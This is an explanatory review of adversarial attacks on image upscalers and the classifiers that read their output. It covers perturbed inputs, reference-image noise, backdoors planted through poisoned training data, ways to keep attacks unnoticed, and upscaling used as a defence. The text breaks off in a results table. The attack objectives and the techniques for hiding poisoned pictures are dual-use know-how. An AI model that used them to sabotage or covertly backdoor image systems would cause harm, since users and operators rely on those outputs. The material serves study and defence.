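# Whether adversarial changes to images can escape the notice of users and classifiers

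## Who could notice an attack, and what they would see

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier (a program that labels images) give the wrong label. The standard example dates from 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Digital images usually record brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. The panda noise was weaker than a single step, so an ordinary 8-bit PNG file could not store it (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). Even when magnified enough to see, the pattern has no recognisable shape.

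Noise this weak works because the attacker uses the classifier's own parameters to calculate which direction of change in each pixel value raises the score of a wrong label. Changing one value this slightly has almost no effect, but a colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 values, and small changes to them can together make the classifier switch labels while a person still sees a panda.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) calls the class under attack the "source class" and the attacker's chosen label the "target class". Suppose a test set holds 50 pictures of war planes, and the classifier mislabels 30 of them, 20 as "truck". If "truck" is the target class, the targeted attack success rate is 40% and the untargeted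 rate is 60%. Some of those errors might have happened without an attack, so the fair comparison is with the same classifier's results on clean (untampered) images. Non-source accuracy is the share of images outside the source class that the classifier labels correctly.

### The pipeline and the ways into it

Many imaging systems run another program before the classifier, such as an upscaler (or super-resolution model), which is trained to turn a low-resolution image into a larger, sharper one. People use upscalers on satellite pictures, medical scans and industrial inspection images. The classifier then labels the enlarged image, and a person using the system may see that image, the label or both.

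An upscaler that doubles the width and height of a picture produces four pixels for every one it receives. It fills in the missing detail from what it learned in training. There is no single right answer, because infinitely many large images would shrink to the same small one, as Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. This can help an attacker hide changes. A clean upscaler also adds fine detail that was absent from the small image, so the presence of such detail doesn't prove there was an attack.

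An attacker can tamper with the input image, the upscaler's training data or the finished model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what it does. In the first case, the attacker perturbs the small picture and relies on the upscaler to carry the perturbation into the enlarged one. An attacker who alters the training data may teach the upscaler to reproduce a perturbation in everything it enlarges, or may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. To attack through the weights, the attacker trains a tampered upscaler and publishes it for others to install. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues consider this the more realistic threat because practitioners routinely download pretrained models or pay others to adapt them, and because the attacker never needs to alter the victim's pictures. An attacker using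 a backdoor does need to alter them, at least to add the trigger.

Where an attack enters also determines which images show signs of it. A perturbed input leaves traces in the small image, which the user can inspect. If the attacker tampers with the weights and uses no trigger, the small image is clean and the perturbation first appears in the enlarged one.

### Whether the attacker has to hide

Reid and colleagues at Oak Ridge set two conditions for a successful attack on an upscaler. The enlarged images should resemble what the user expects, both to the eye and in quality metrics, and the classifier should still perform well on every class except the source class. If the user notices a problem with either, they write, the user may abandon the upscaler or the classifier, which would defeat the attack. Either condition can fail without the other. An upscaler might produce good-looking images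 that reduce the classifier's accuracy on every class, or it might discolour every aeroplane without affecting accuracy on the other classes. The team reports that its own attacks were still visible to the eye.

In practice, an attack here has to go unnoticed to succeed, but Elsayed and colleagues say that this is not part of the definition of an adversarial example. They use a definition from Goodfellow and others, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and they describe the belief that such inputs must be imperceptible as a common misunderstanding. Their reason is partly logical. They wanted to know whether the same noise can mislead people, and if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for people, because a change that alters someone's answer has altered what that person perceives.

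Their experiment supports this claim. They showed 38 people pictures from pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, for around a fifteenth of a second each. Some pictures had adversarial noise of 32 brightness steps, which was strong enough to notice on the screen. Viewers made more mistakes on these than on clean pictures or pictures with the same noise turned upside down, which suggests that the errors came from the noise's pattern and not merely from lower image quality. (The difference between the two kinds of noisy picture was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.) People with no time limit generally still saw the right object. Visible noise can therefore mislead a viewer who has only a moment to look. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) likewise treats imperceptibility to human observers as an additional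 requirement in many applications, separate from the basic aim of causing an error with a small change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise a more practical objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker receives an image that someone else picked and may change it only in ways no human could detect. A freer one may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Others may submit any input that would not arouse suspicion, or any input that carries some required content, and the freest may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face each constraint. They could not find a compelling case for the strictest constraint, which a large share of the research assumed.

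Their examples of attackers who have no need to hide are persuasive. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they are knowingly taking part. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image draws it from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, or could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

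Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that many attackers would gain from being less noticeable, because they could deny the attack more easily or continue it for longer before being detected. This applies almost exactly to the tampered upscaler. Its publisher needs strangers to keep it installed, and every picture they enlarge is another chance for them to notice the tampering, whereas the pirate needs the stream to stay up for only one evening. Gilmer and colleagues were also writing about inputs to a finished model, and they set aside tampering with training data as a separate problem. The Oak Ridge requirement comes from a kind of attack they did not survey, so it is not really a counterexample to their argument.

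The strictest constraint in the Oak Ridge report is that the pictures also match the expected ones in quality scores. This attacker doesn't need to meet it if the user has nothing to compare the enlarged picture with. The picture then only has to show the right content and look like something a working upscaler might produce. Matching scores matter when somebody compares the pictures, for example by running a clean upscaler alongside.

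Hiding an attack matters for a different reason when people may examine the same objects that a machine reads. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical examples with different kinds and amounts of noise and decided by majority vote which levels were imperceptible. For one common kind, in which every pixel may change, they chose a noise budget (ε) of 16/255, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than 16 of the 255 steps. Six people's judgment of one kind of material is weak evidence for a general threshold, but it is better than the attacker's own opinion. In *SCOOTER* (2025), viewers easily told authentic images from ones made by attacks that earlier papers had called imperceptible.

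Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers on models that learn without labelled data, among which they include upscalers. They found that most attacks use a distance measure to limit how much they alter a sample. But distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change on any of the usual pixel measures, though hardly anyone would notice it.

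### Four kinds of observer

Whether an attack is noticeable depends on who is looking. The least well-equipped observer is a person with a single enlarged image, who can only look for artefacts, which are visible flaws that processing introduces, such as speckle in a clear sky, ripples along the edge of a wing or a colour that looks wrong. Clean upscalers also leave artefacts, so a flaw does not prove tampering. Whether the person notices an attack depends heavily on how long they look and whether they have any reason to be suspicious, and the typical user of an upscaler probably has none.

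An attack is far harder to hide from a person who can compare the image with an original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this kind. People saw a small patch of an image for one second and, after a gap of a quarter of a second, saw another patch and had to say whether the two were the same. A slight change of tint that nobody would question in a single photograph may be obvious in such a test.

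Another observer reads accuracy figures and may never open a picture. This person needs a set of images with known labels, and can detect more if the figures are broken down by class. Suppose a classifier has 20 equally common classes and gets 90% of each right. If an attack pushes one class down to 10% and leaves the rest alone, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, which a busy engineer might put down to a change in the data. With only five classes it would fall to 74%, which is hard to overlook. In either case, a table with a separate row for each class would make the drop obvious. Non-source accuracy is therefore not enough for a defender, because it can stay high while accuracy on the source class collapses.

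The fourth observer is an automatic detector, a program that inspects images for statistical signs of tampering. These signs can be invisible to a person, and the detector does not need the classifier's output. For example, the detector in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) examines only the enlarged image.

An attack can get past any one of these observers and fail with another. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) treats visual stealth and automatic detection as separate factors in whether an attack works in practice, and adds a third, which is whether the perturbation survives ordinary image processing. JPEG compression, for example, can remove a subtle perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Noise too faint to see may therefore not survive, which gives the attacker a reason to make it stronger and more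 visible.

### Measuring how far an image has changed

Researchers seldom have people available to judge every image, so they use formulas that compare an image with a reference. Three of these formulas are common in research on upscalers.

The simplest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference between the two images at each pixel, square it, and average over all the pixels. For images with 255 brightness steps,

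PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels, and a higher figure means a closer match. If every pixel is off by the same amount, the MSE is just that amount squared:

| Error at every pixel | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 64 | 30.1 dB |

Each doubling of the error lowers PSNR by about 6 dB. A noise budget of 8/255 caps the change at every pixel, so an attacker who stays within it cannot push an image's PSNR against the original below 30.1 dB.

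The errors an upscaler normally makes when guessing missing detail are larger than noise of 8/255. The clean upscalers that Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested scored on average between 26 and 28 dB against the true high-resolution images, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 to 13 steps per pixel. Adding noise of 8/255 to the output of an upscaler that scores 27 dB lowers the score only to about 25.3 dB if the noise is unrelated to the existing errors. A tampered upscaler therefore has to be judged against a clean one's score, and the gap may be small.

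PSNR also doesn't depend on where the errors are or what they look like. Changing every pixel by 8 steps gives 30.1 dB, and so does changing only 1% of the pixels by 80 steps, although the second image could have a glaring blotch in one corner. Blur is a well-known problem for PSNR because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it changes an image a great deal to the eye but rather little in squared error.

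SSIM, the structural similarity index, was an attempt to do better. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is adapted to pick out structure in a scene, and that a quality measure should therefore register the loss of structure. The index compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other,

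SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its pixels, which reflects contrast, and σₓᵧ measures how much the brightness of corresponding pixels in the two windows varies together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when a window is very dark or nearly uniform. Identical images score 1.

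SSIM can distinguish between changes to a patch of plain grey sky that PSNR scores the same. Brightening the whole patch from 128 to 136 lowers SSIM only to 0.998. Raising a random half of the pixels by 8 steps and lowering the rest by 8 leaves the average unchanged, but lowers SSIM to about 0.48 with the usual constants. The PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases. Perturbations tend to resemble the random change more than the brightening, so SSIM can register them in smooth areas where PSNR makes them look harmless.

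LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), developed by Zhang and colleagues, passes both images through a neural network already trained on another task, such as classification, and compares the network's internal responses layer by layer. The weights that combine these comparisons come from people's judgements. The team showed people an image patch and two distorted versions of it, asked which version was closer to the original, and gathered about 484,000 answers. A lower score means the images are closer, and identical images score 0. In that study, LPIPS agreed with people's choices better than PSNR or SSIM did. However, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* that all three can agree poorly with viewers on images from modern upscalers.

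High image quality scores don't guarantee that a classifier will work well either, so a user who checks the pictures still has to check the labels. Retnanto et al. (2025), in *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, enlarged satellite images and then had a program divide them into regions by type. They found that neither PSNR nor SSIM, two measures of image quality, reliably indicated which upscaler worked best for that task. The study didn't involve any tampering.

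PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS also require a reference image, which the ordinary user doesn't have. Researchers have one because they usually start with a high-resolution photograph, shrink it, upscale it again and compare the result with the original. Users enlarge a picture because no better version is available. In real use, a matching high-resolution image is often extremely difficult to obtain, according to *Unsupervised Image Super-Resolution Reconstruction Based on Real-World Degradation Patterns* (2025). Two of the test collections in *Joint Geometric and Trajectory Consistency Learning for One-Step Real-World Super-Resolution* (2026) consist of old photos, film scenes and pictures from social media for which no original exists.

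A cautious user could run a measure that scores a single image without a reference. These measures estimate whether a picture looks good, not whether it is faithful. Su and colleagues found that they tend to give higher scores to richly textured results even where the upscaler has got details such as written characters wrong, so a perturbation that passes for texture might well go undetected. The user still has the small input image, but it lacks the detail in question. The most useful remaining comparison is probably with the output of a second upscaler from an unrelated source, but few people would think of running one unless they were already suspicious.

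## Noise added to a small image before it is enlarged

An attacker who can reach a picture before it goes into an upscaler can leave the upscaler alone and perturb the picture instead. In 2018 a team led by Minghao Yin used this kind of noise to mislead programs that classified or captioned the enlarged picture. A year later Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked how badly the noise could damage the enlargement itself. Their attacker knows the upscaler's parameters, has a noise budget ε and looks for the perturbed image X that solves

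maximise ‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂, with every pixel of X within ε of the same pixel in X₀.

X₀ is the original small image and f is the upscaler, so f(X₀) is the enlargement the user would normally get. The double bars stand for the distance between two enlargements, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every pixel. The limit on each pixel keeps the altered small image close to the original, while the objective makes its enlargement as different as possible from f(X₀). The attacker doesn't need a true high-resolution picture, because f(X₀) serves as the reference. The formula contains no class label, so the attack doesn't aim for any particular wrong answer from a classifier.

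Choi and colleagues attacked eight trained upscalers, all of which quadruple an image's width and height, with noise budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. For comparison, they also attacked bicubic interpolation, an older, untrained method that computes each new pixel as a fixed weighted sum of nearby ones. On five test pictures, with a budget of 8/255, the perturbed inputs for an upscaler called EDSR scored 41.37 dB against the originals, while the enlargements scored 17.05 dB against EDSR's normal output. The typical error per pixel grew from about 2 brightness steps to about 36, and ripples like fingerprints ran across the pictures. Every method except bicubic interpolation made the noise much worse.

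The team saw no obvious difference between the clean and perturbed inputs, and cited a rule that two images look identical if their peak signal-to-noise ratio is above 30 dB. Any noise within a budget of 8/255 gives a ratio of at least 30.1 dB, so meeting the rule is weak evidence that viewers would miss the noise. Determining what viewers see at a given budget requires a test with people.

### Why some upscalers amplify noise more

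The damage varied widely between upscalers. These are the results for a set of 100 photographs, again at 8/255 (a lower PSNR means more damage):

| Upscaler | Parameters (millions) | Convolutional layers | Trained with a GAN | PSNR of enlarged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 dB |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 dB |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 dB |
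| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 dB |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 dB |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 dB |

RRDB and ESRGAN have the same structure, so the 5 dB gap between them must come from their training. ESRGAN's developers trained it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs the upscaler with a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. This rewards the upscaler for producing sharp, convincing texture. Choi and colleagues argue that an upscaler trained this way also turns faint perturbations into strong texture.

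Larger upscalers also tended to do worse, although RCAN, with more than twice as many layers as RRDB, degraded slightly less. One reason is that noise spreads through the layers. Each convolutional layer computes a value from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so after many layers a single input pixel can affect a wide area of the output. To measure the spread, the team perturbed only the middle of each picture and scored only the area around it. ESRGAN's output in that unperturbed area still fell below 30 dB at almost every noise budget. Upscalers chosen for their crisp results may therefore be easy to disrupt.

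In these tests the attacker had the parameters of the upscaler under attack. An attacker without them can compute the noise on a different upscaler, but it may not work on the target. Noise computed on each of the other seven upscalers worked on ESRGAN, whose outputs scored between 15 and 19 dB, but hardly affected CARN-M, which stayed above 33 dB. Choi and colleagues also computed single patterns that spoil any picture they are added to. Such a pattern did slightly less damage than noise made for one picture, but an attacker could compute it once and reuse it.

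### A ruined picture and a wrong one

Anyone who opens a picture covered in fingerprint-like ripples can see that something has gone wrong. They may blame the upscaler or the camera rather than an attacker, but they are unlikely to rely on the picture. The attack is therefore a poor way to mislead a viewer, though it can deny someone a usable enlargement or disrupt a system in which nobody looks at the pictures.

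Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce an enlargement that looks normal but shows the wrong thing. They chose noise that pulled the output towards a high-resolution picture of the attacker's choice, rather than noise that pushed it away from its normal appearance. In one example, the small image came from a video frame of a face with open eyes, and the target was an adjacent frame with the eyes half closed. With a noise budget of 16/255, the perturbed small image still looked more like the open-eyed frame, but the enlargement looked more like the target. Ten of 20 viewers said that the eyes in the enlargement were closed. In another example, the number 87 on a score card became 89 after enlargement, and all 20 viewers read it as 89.

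A viewer has no reason to suspect the wrong number, since 89 is as ordinary as 87, and the small image may be too coarse for the change to show. But the evidence is thin. Choi and colleagues present the two examples as demonstrations, with no success rate over a larger set, and in both the target differed only a little from the original. They also allowed twice as much noise as in the comparison above. Viewers judged only the enlarged pictures, so it is not known whether the small ones would have looked tampered with.

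### Upscalers that work at any scale

Each upscaler in the 2019 tests enlarged images by one fixed factor. Newer designs can enlarge by any factor because they represent a picture as a continuous function. The network takes a position and returns the colour there, so a larger enlargement samples more positions. The older attack suits these designs poorly because it repeatedly computes the whole enlarged picture, which at ×30 has 900 times as many pixels as the small image.

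Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that works across scales in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*. It compares the clean and perturbed versions at a few random positions in each part of the picture, so the computation it needs does not grow with the scale, and one perturbed image spoils every enlargement made from it. A second term in the objective increases the contrast between neighbouring positions, which adds fine detail. Upscalers reconstruct such detail poorly, and adding it helps the noise work against other upscalers, although the gain is small.

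The results below are for LIIF, the upscaler that introduced this approach, on 100 photographs:

| Noise budget | Small image | Enlarged ×2 | Enlarged ×4 | Enlarged ×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 54.75 dB | 37.16 dB | 35.77 dB | 35.79 dB |
| 2/255 | 49.15 dB | 28.97 dB | 27.14 dB | 27.74 dB |
| 4/255 | 43.77 dB | 21.96 dB | 20.36 dB | 21.29 dB |
| 8/255 | 38.36 dB | 17.85 dB | 16.62 dB | 17.75 dB |
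| 16/255 | 32.52 dB | 15.54 dB | 14.63 dB | 15.91 dB |

Noise of a single brightness step does little damage to the enlarged image, but four steps are enough to ruin it. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 steps lowers the score by only about 2 dB more, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to use the larger budget. Very slight enlargements are also damaged, though less. At ×1.01, which adds only a few pixels to the height and width, the output scored 27.10 dB at a budget of 8/255, about 11 dB below the small image. At ×1.5 it scored 19.15 dB, and from ×2 upwards the scale makes little further difference.

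Huang and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare pictures, which Choi and colleagues had not done for their small images. Each person saw ten pairs of small images, one clean and one perturbed, and said which had the higher quality. They could not decide in 44.49% of cases, preferred the perturbed image in 28.99% and preferred the clean one in 26.52%. The almost even split between the two preferences suggests that those who chose were largely guessing. But the question was about quality, and a viewer might notice a difference without thinking either picture worse. The perturbation was obvious in the enlarged versions, which are the pictures the user wants, and people preferred the clean one in 84.33% of cases.

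Programs that read the enlarged pictures suffered as well:

| Task | Accuracy on clean small images | After clean enlargement | After enlargement of perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 42.5% | 43.4% | 26.4% |
| Detecting faces | 56.27% | 77.00% | 19.99% |
| Reading house numbers | 54.25% | 55.15% | 25.02% |

For text and house numbers, the upscaler improved accuracy by less than one percentage point and exposed the system to a loss of 17 to 30 points. Given those figures, an operator might well decide not to use it. The comparison does not include accuracy on the perturbed small images before enlargement, so some of the loss may not be due to the upscaler.

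The same attack has a legitimate use in which the damage is meant to be noticed. Huang and colleagues suggest that image libraries and streaming services could add the noise to their low-resolution previews. The preview would look normal, but anyone who enlarged it instead of paying for the full version would get a distorted picture.

### Reference pictures and diffusion upscalers

Some upscalers take both the small image and a sharp reference picture of something similar, from which they borrow texture. In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang (2026) added noise to the reference and left every bit of the small image unchanged, so a user who compares the small image with a trusted copy or checks its digital signature will find nothing wrong. Users also rarely see the reference picture. With noise limited to 8/255, the worst-affected upscaler's fidelity to the true high-resolution images fell by 12 dB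 in one of the test collections. In a separate check, random noise within the same limit reduced fidelity by no more than 0.2 dB for any of the four upscalers, so the damage comes from the pattern of the noise.

Two of the four upscalers shrink the reference picture before using it, which smooths away part of the noise. On one collection, these two lost only 3.6 and 5.0 dB, while the other two lost 9.3 and 10.6 dB. The attack also worked better when the reference closely resembled the small image, because the upscaler then borrows more from it. Such a reference therefore gives the best results when clean and the worst when perturbed. The damage appears in the enlargement as visible, chaotic texture.

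Dai and Jiang left out upscalers based on diffusion models, which many developers now use. These start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the small image as a guide. Because of the randomness, an attacker has no single normal output to push away from. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that ordinary upscalers modify the pixels of the small image and can carry its noise into the enlargement, whereas a diffusion upscaler is more isolated from those pixels. That work uses diffusion upscaling to clean noise out of pictures before classification, and success at that task is weaker evidence that diffusion upscalers resist noise aimed at them. *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) names sensitivity to noise levels as a possible weakness of these models but does not investigate it.

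Diffusion may also make a successful attack harder to spot. *Improving the Stability and Efficiency of Diffusion Models for Content Consistent Super-Resolution* (2024) reports that four diffusion upscalers, each run twice on the same input, produced different textures and details each time. Generative upscalers also invent details often enough that *Hallucination Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. A user who has seen upscalers do this without an attack could easily dismiss an altered detail as an ordinary error. Running the upscaler a second time is an easy check, but a difference between the two results would not be evidence of an attack.

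### Upscaling as a defence

Enlarging a picture does not always strengthen the noise in it. By 2019 Aamir Mustafa and others had proposed upscaling images to protect classifiers. Two later studies appear to disagree about whether noise made to fool a classifier can survive upscaling.

Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, wanted the noise to survive enlargement. In their setup, which reverses the usual roles, the picture's owner adds the noise and shares only small versions. The opponent is a stranger who enlarges them to run face recognition or some other classifier. The owner doesn't know which upscaler or classifier the stranger uses. In one test, the team computed noise with a small classifier that covered ten classes and added it directly to images 56 pixels square. An upscaler then enlarged them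 to 224 pixels square for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

The test used 300 images that the large classifier had labelled correctly after a clean enlargement. With a noise budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness steps, the classifier mislabelled 88.8% of them. At 0.03, nearly 8 steps, it mislabelled 95.8%, but the stranger would be more likely to notice the noise. At the lower budget the small images scored 40.07 dB against clean ones and the enlargements 30.34 dB, with an SSIM of 0.86. At the higher budget those figures fell to 30.57 dB, 21.83 dB and 0.51. A poor enlargement doesn't bother the owner, who only needs the classifier to fail. But Rajabi and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength, so the loss of picture quality may account for some of the errors.

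Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, wanted the noise gone. Their attacker perturbs a picture that is already the right size for the classifier. The defender doubles its width and height with an upscaler, shrinks it back to its original size and only then classifies it. The defender can also add a diffusion step, which mixes random noise into the picture and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's. The team tested a classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The attacker had a noise budget of 4/255 and ignored the defence when computing the noise:

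| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0% |
| Enlarge and shrink | 73.68% | 30.70% |
| Diffusion | 74.52% | 38.37% |
| Both | 74.00% | 49.92% |

The disagreement comes partly from the size of the image given to the classifier. In the privacy test, the classifier receives the enlarged image, where each perturbed pixel has become a patch of 16 pixels. In the defence, it receives an image that the defender has shrunk again. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which cancels some of the remaining noise.

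The noise was also made differently. Park and colleagues' attacker refined it repeatedly against the exact classifier in use, which probably made it strong but fragile. Choi and colleagues had seen similar fragility in noise aimed at an upscaler. When they shrank the attacked input by one pixel and resized it back, the score of EDSR's output rose from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. The picture owner's noise came from a single calculation on a different classifier, so it depended less on exact pixel values.

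The results also conflict less than they seem to. After the pictures were enlarged and shrunk, ResNet-50 labelled 73.68% of clean ones correctly but only 30.70% of attacked ones, so the noise still cut its accuracy by more than half. Upscaling weakened the attack but did not stop it, and accuracy on attacked pictures stayed just under 50% even with diffusion added.

An attacker who knows about the defence can plan for it. The figures in the table were obtained with a version of ESRGAN, the upscaler that amplified noise most in the 2019 tests, and an attacker could try to exploit that weakness. Park and colleagues did test attacks that took the defence into account, but they used longer diffusion than in the table and replaced ESRGAN with a more efficient model, MDSR. Against one such attack, on the same classifier and with the same noise budget, the combined defence kept 52.92% accuracy and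 diffusion alone 40.93%. Against another, designed specifically to defeat diffusion, the figures were 43.75% and 28.13%. The upscaler helped in both cases, but it remains unclear how ESRGAN would hold up against an informed attacker.

This defence can interfere with the detection of other kinds of tampering. *TGIF2* (2026) describes the same enlarge-and-shrink step, using the upscaler Real-ESRGAN, as an attack on programs that detect forged photographs. The processed pictures scored only 18.8 dB against the originals, and programs that locate edited regions did much worse on them. A defender who cleans every incoming picture this way could therefore erase the traces that a forgery detector needs. Cleaning the input also does not help against the tampered upscalers of Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, because that attack needs no access to the input.

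## An upscaler that misbehaves only when it meets a trigger

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an upscaler by poisoning its training data. Developers train an upscaler on pairs of pictures, each made up of a sharp photograph and a shrunken copy. The upscaler enlarges the copy, and the training procedure adjusts the upscaler's weights to bring the result closer to the photograph. The procedure cannot check whether the large picture in a pair is the right one.

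The attacker takes some of these pairs, adds a trigger to the small picture and replaces the large one with a target picture. The upscaler learns to enlarge pictures normally from the clean pairs, but it also learns from the poisoned pairs to produce the target picture whenever the trigger is present. Poisoning doesn't require a trigger, and the Oak Ridge team tried it without one, but a trigger lets the attacker choose when the upscaler misbehaves.

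Someone could notice the attack when inspecting the training data or when using the finished upscaler. In the training data, the trigger may be visible, or a large picture may not match its small counterpart. The finished upscaler behaves normally until it receives a picture with the trigger. The user might then spot the trigger in the small picture or see something wrong in the enlargement.

### Earlier backdoors and their mismatched pictures

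In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the first backdoor for networks that turn one image into another. They trained upscalers and noise-removing networks to output a picture of a bug whenever the input contained a trigger, a faint pattern of noise. With the trigger present, one version of the upscaler ESRGAN produced pictures with an SSIM of 0.997 against the bug picture. On clean inputs, it worked as well as an untampered ESRGAN.

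Anyone who receives a picture of a bug instead of an enlarged photograph will notice, but the team also made a subtler backdoor for noise-removing networks. When the trigger is present, the network cleans the picture as usual and also adds faint noise that misleads classifiers. The attack succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on three classifiers that the team had not used to compute the noise.

The attacker in this work trains the network and publishes the finished model, so outsiders never need to see the training pictures. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for a developer to train on it. The attack targets upscalers that use a reference picture, and puts the trigger in that picture. The large picture in every poisoned pair was the same scene, containing letters, buildings and plants.

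A developer who browsed this dataset would keep finding that scene paired with small pictures of other things. A simple program could also find the poisoned pairs by shrinking each large picture and comparing it with the small one. In the main tests, a fifth of the pairs were poisoned, though a tenth was enough to plant the backdoor in one upscaler.

The results also varied by upscaler and trigger. On one test collection, the best trigger made the upscaler MASA-SR produce pictures that scored 30.8 dB for similarity to the target scene. With another upscaler, TTSR, no trigger scored above 16.3 dB, which indicates a poor copy. A trigger that shifted the colours failed on MASA-SR, possibly because that upscaler's training already includes random colour changes.

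### Making the large picture pass inspection

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, set out to hide the mismatch. Their attacker also publishes a dataset and doesn't know which upscaler a developer will train on it. Instead of replacing the large picture, the attacker alters it so that it still looks like the original but resembles the target picture in a network's features, meaning its internal responses to an image. If y is the original large picture, y′ the altered one and t the target, the attacker looks for the y′ that solves

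minimise ‖φ(y′) − φ(t)‖₂, with ‖y′ − y‖₂ no greater than δ.

Here φ(y′) stands for the features the network computes from y′. The objective brings these closer to the target's features, while δ limits the total difference in pixel values between the altered picture and the original. The attack relies on the fact that two pictures can look alike to a person and still have very different features. Features usually agree with human judgement, but an attacker can search for exceptions.

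The trigger is faint noise added to the small picture. Guo and colleagues computed it on a substitute upscaler and penalised changes that would make it easier to see. The poisoned large pictures scored much closer to their originals than those in Jiang and colleagues' bug attack:

| Attack | PSNR against the original | Typical error per pixel | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 5.25 dB | 139 brightness steps | 0.10 |
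| BadSR | 28.97 dB | 9 brightness steps | 0.69 |

The comparison slightly favors BadSR, because the earlier attacker had no need to disguise training pictures that nobody else would see. Guo and colleagues describe their altered pictures as almost identical to the originals, but they did not test this with viewers. An SSIM of 0.69 is not especially high. Clean enlargements by EDSR, one of the upscalers they attacked, scored 0.83 on the DIV2K collection, so by this measure the enlargements were closer to the true pictures than the poisoned versions were.

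A developer who sees only the altered picture might still accept it as a slightly noisy photograph. But the team poisoned DIV2K, a standard collection, so a developer could compare the pictures with a trusted copy. An attacker would avoid that check by publishing new photographs.

The team poisoned 10% of the pairs in its main tests, so a developer who opened 20 at random would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair. The attack therefore depends on the altered pictures looking normal. Poisoning only 5% of the pairs reduced the success rate on one upscaler, LIIF, from 86% to 68%.

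Hiding the changes reduced the attack's success only slightly. When the team allowed much larger changes to the high-resolution pictures, success on LIIF rose only from 85.7% to 88.9%, while the PSNR of those pictures fell from 29.0 to 19.8 dB.

### What the backdoored upscalers did

Guo and colleagues trained five upscalers on the poisoned data. Four of them, EDSR, RCAN, ESRGAN and LIIF, also appeared in the work on perturbed inputs. The fifth, SwinIR, has a newer, transformer-based design. The PSNR and target-feature results below are for DIV2K, and the classifier results are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Arrows show the change from a clean upscaler to a backdoored one.

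| Upscaler | PSNR on clean inputs | Target features with trigger | Classifier accuracy on clean inputs | Classifier attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 29.25 → 29.07 dB | 87.8% | 91.2 → 89.4% | 78.6% |
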